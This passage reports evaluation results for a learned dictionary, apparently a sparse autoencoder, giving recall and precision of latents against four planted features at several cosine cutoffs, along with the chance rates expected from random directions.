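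- Cosine: signed, because the latents' activations can't be negative.
- Recall at 0.90: 2 of 4 planted features.
- Precision at 0.90: 3 of 6 latents with many-to-one counting, and 2 of 6 with one-to-one counting. The difference is d2, a near-copy of d1.
- Chance rate at 0.90: 1.7% for six random directions in six dimensions.
- Contamination allowed at 0.90: up to 0.48 of one other feature.
- Mean best cosine: 0.87 over the features and 0.74 over the latents.

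The table gives both curves in full. Since the chance rate falls as the cutoff rises, the last column gives the chance rate at the upper end of each range.

| Cutoff t | Recall | Precision, many-to-one | Precision, one-to-one | Chance rate at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 0.71 | 4/4 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 20% |
| above 0.71, up to 0.85 | 3/4 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 4.5% |
| above 0.85, up to 0.93 | 2/4 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 0.7% |
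| above 0.93, up to 0.95 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0.3% |
| above 0.95, up to 1.00 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0% |

Readers who prefer the signal-processing convention of 0.99 can use the recall of 1/4 in the last row. Those comparing the dictionary with results at 0.80 can use the recall of 3/4 in the second row, though random directions would score about 9% at that cutoff.
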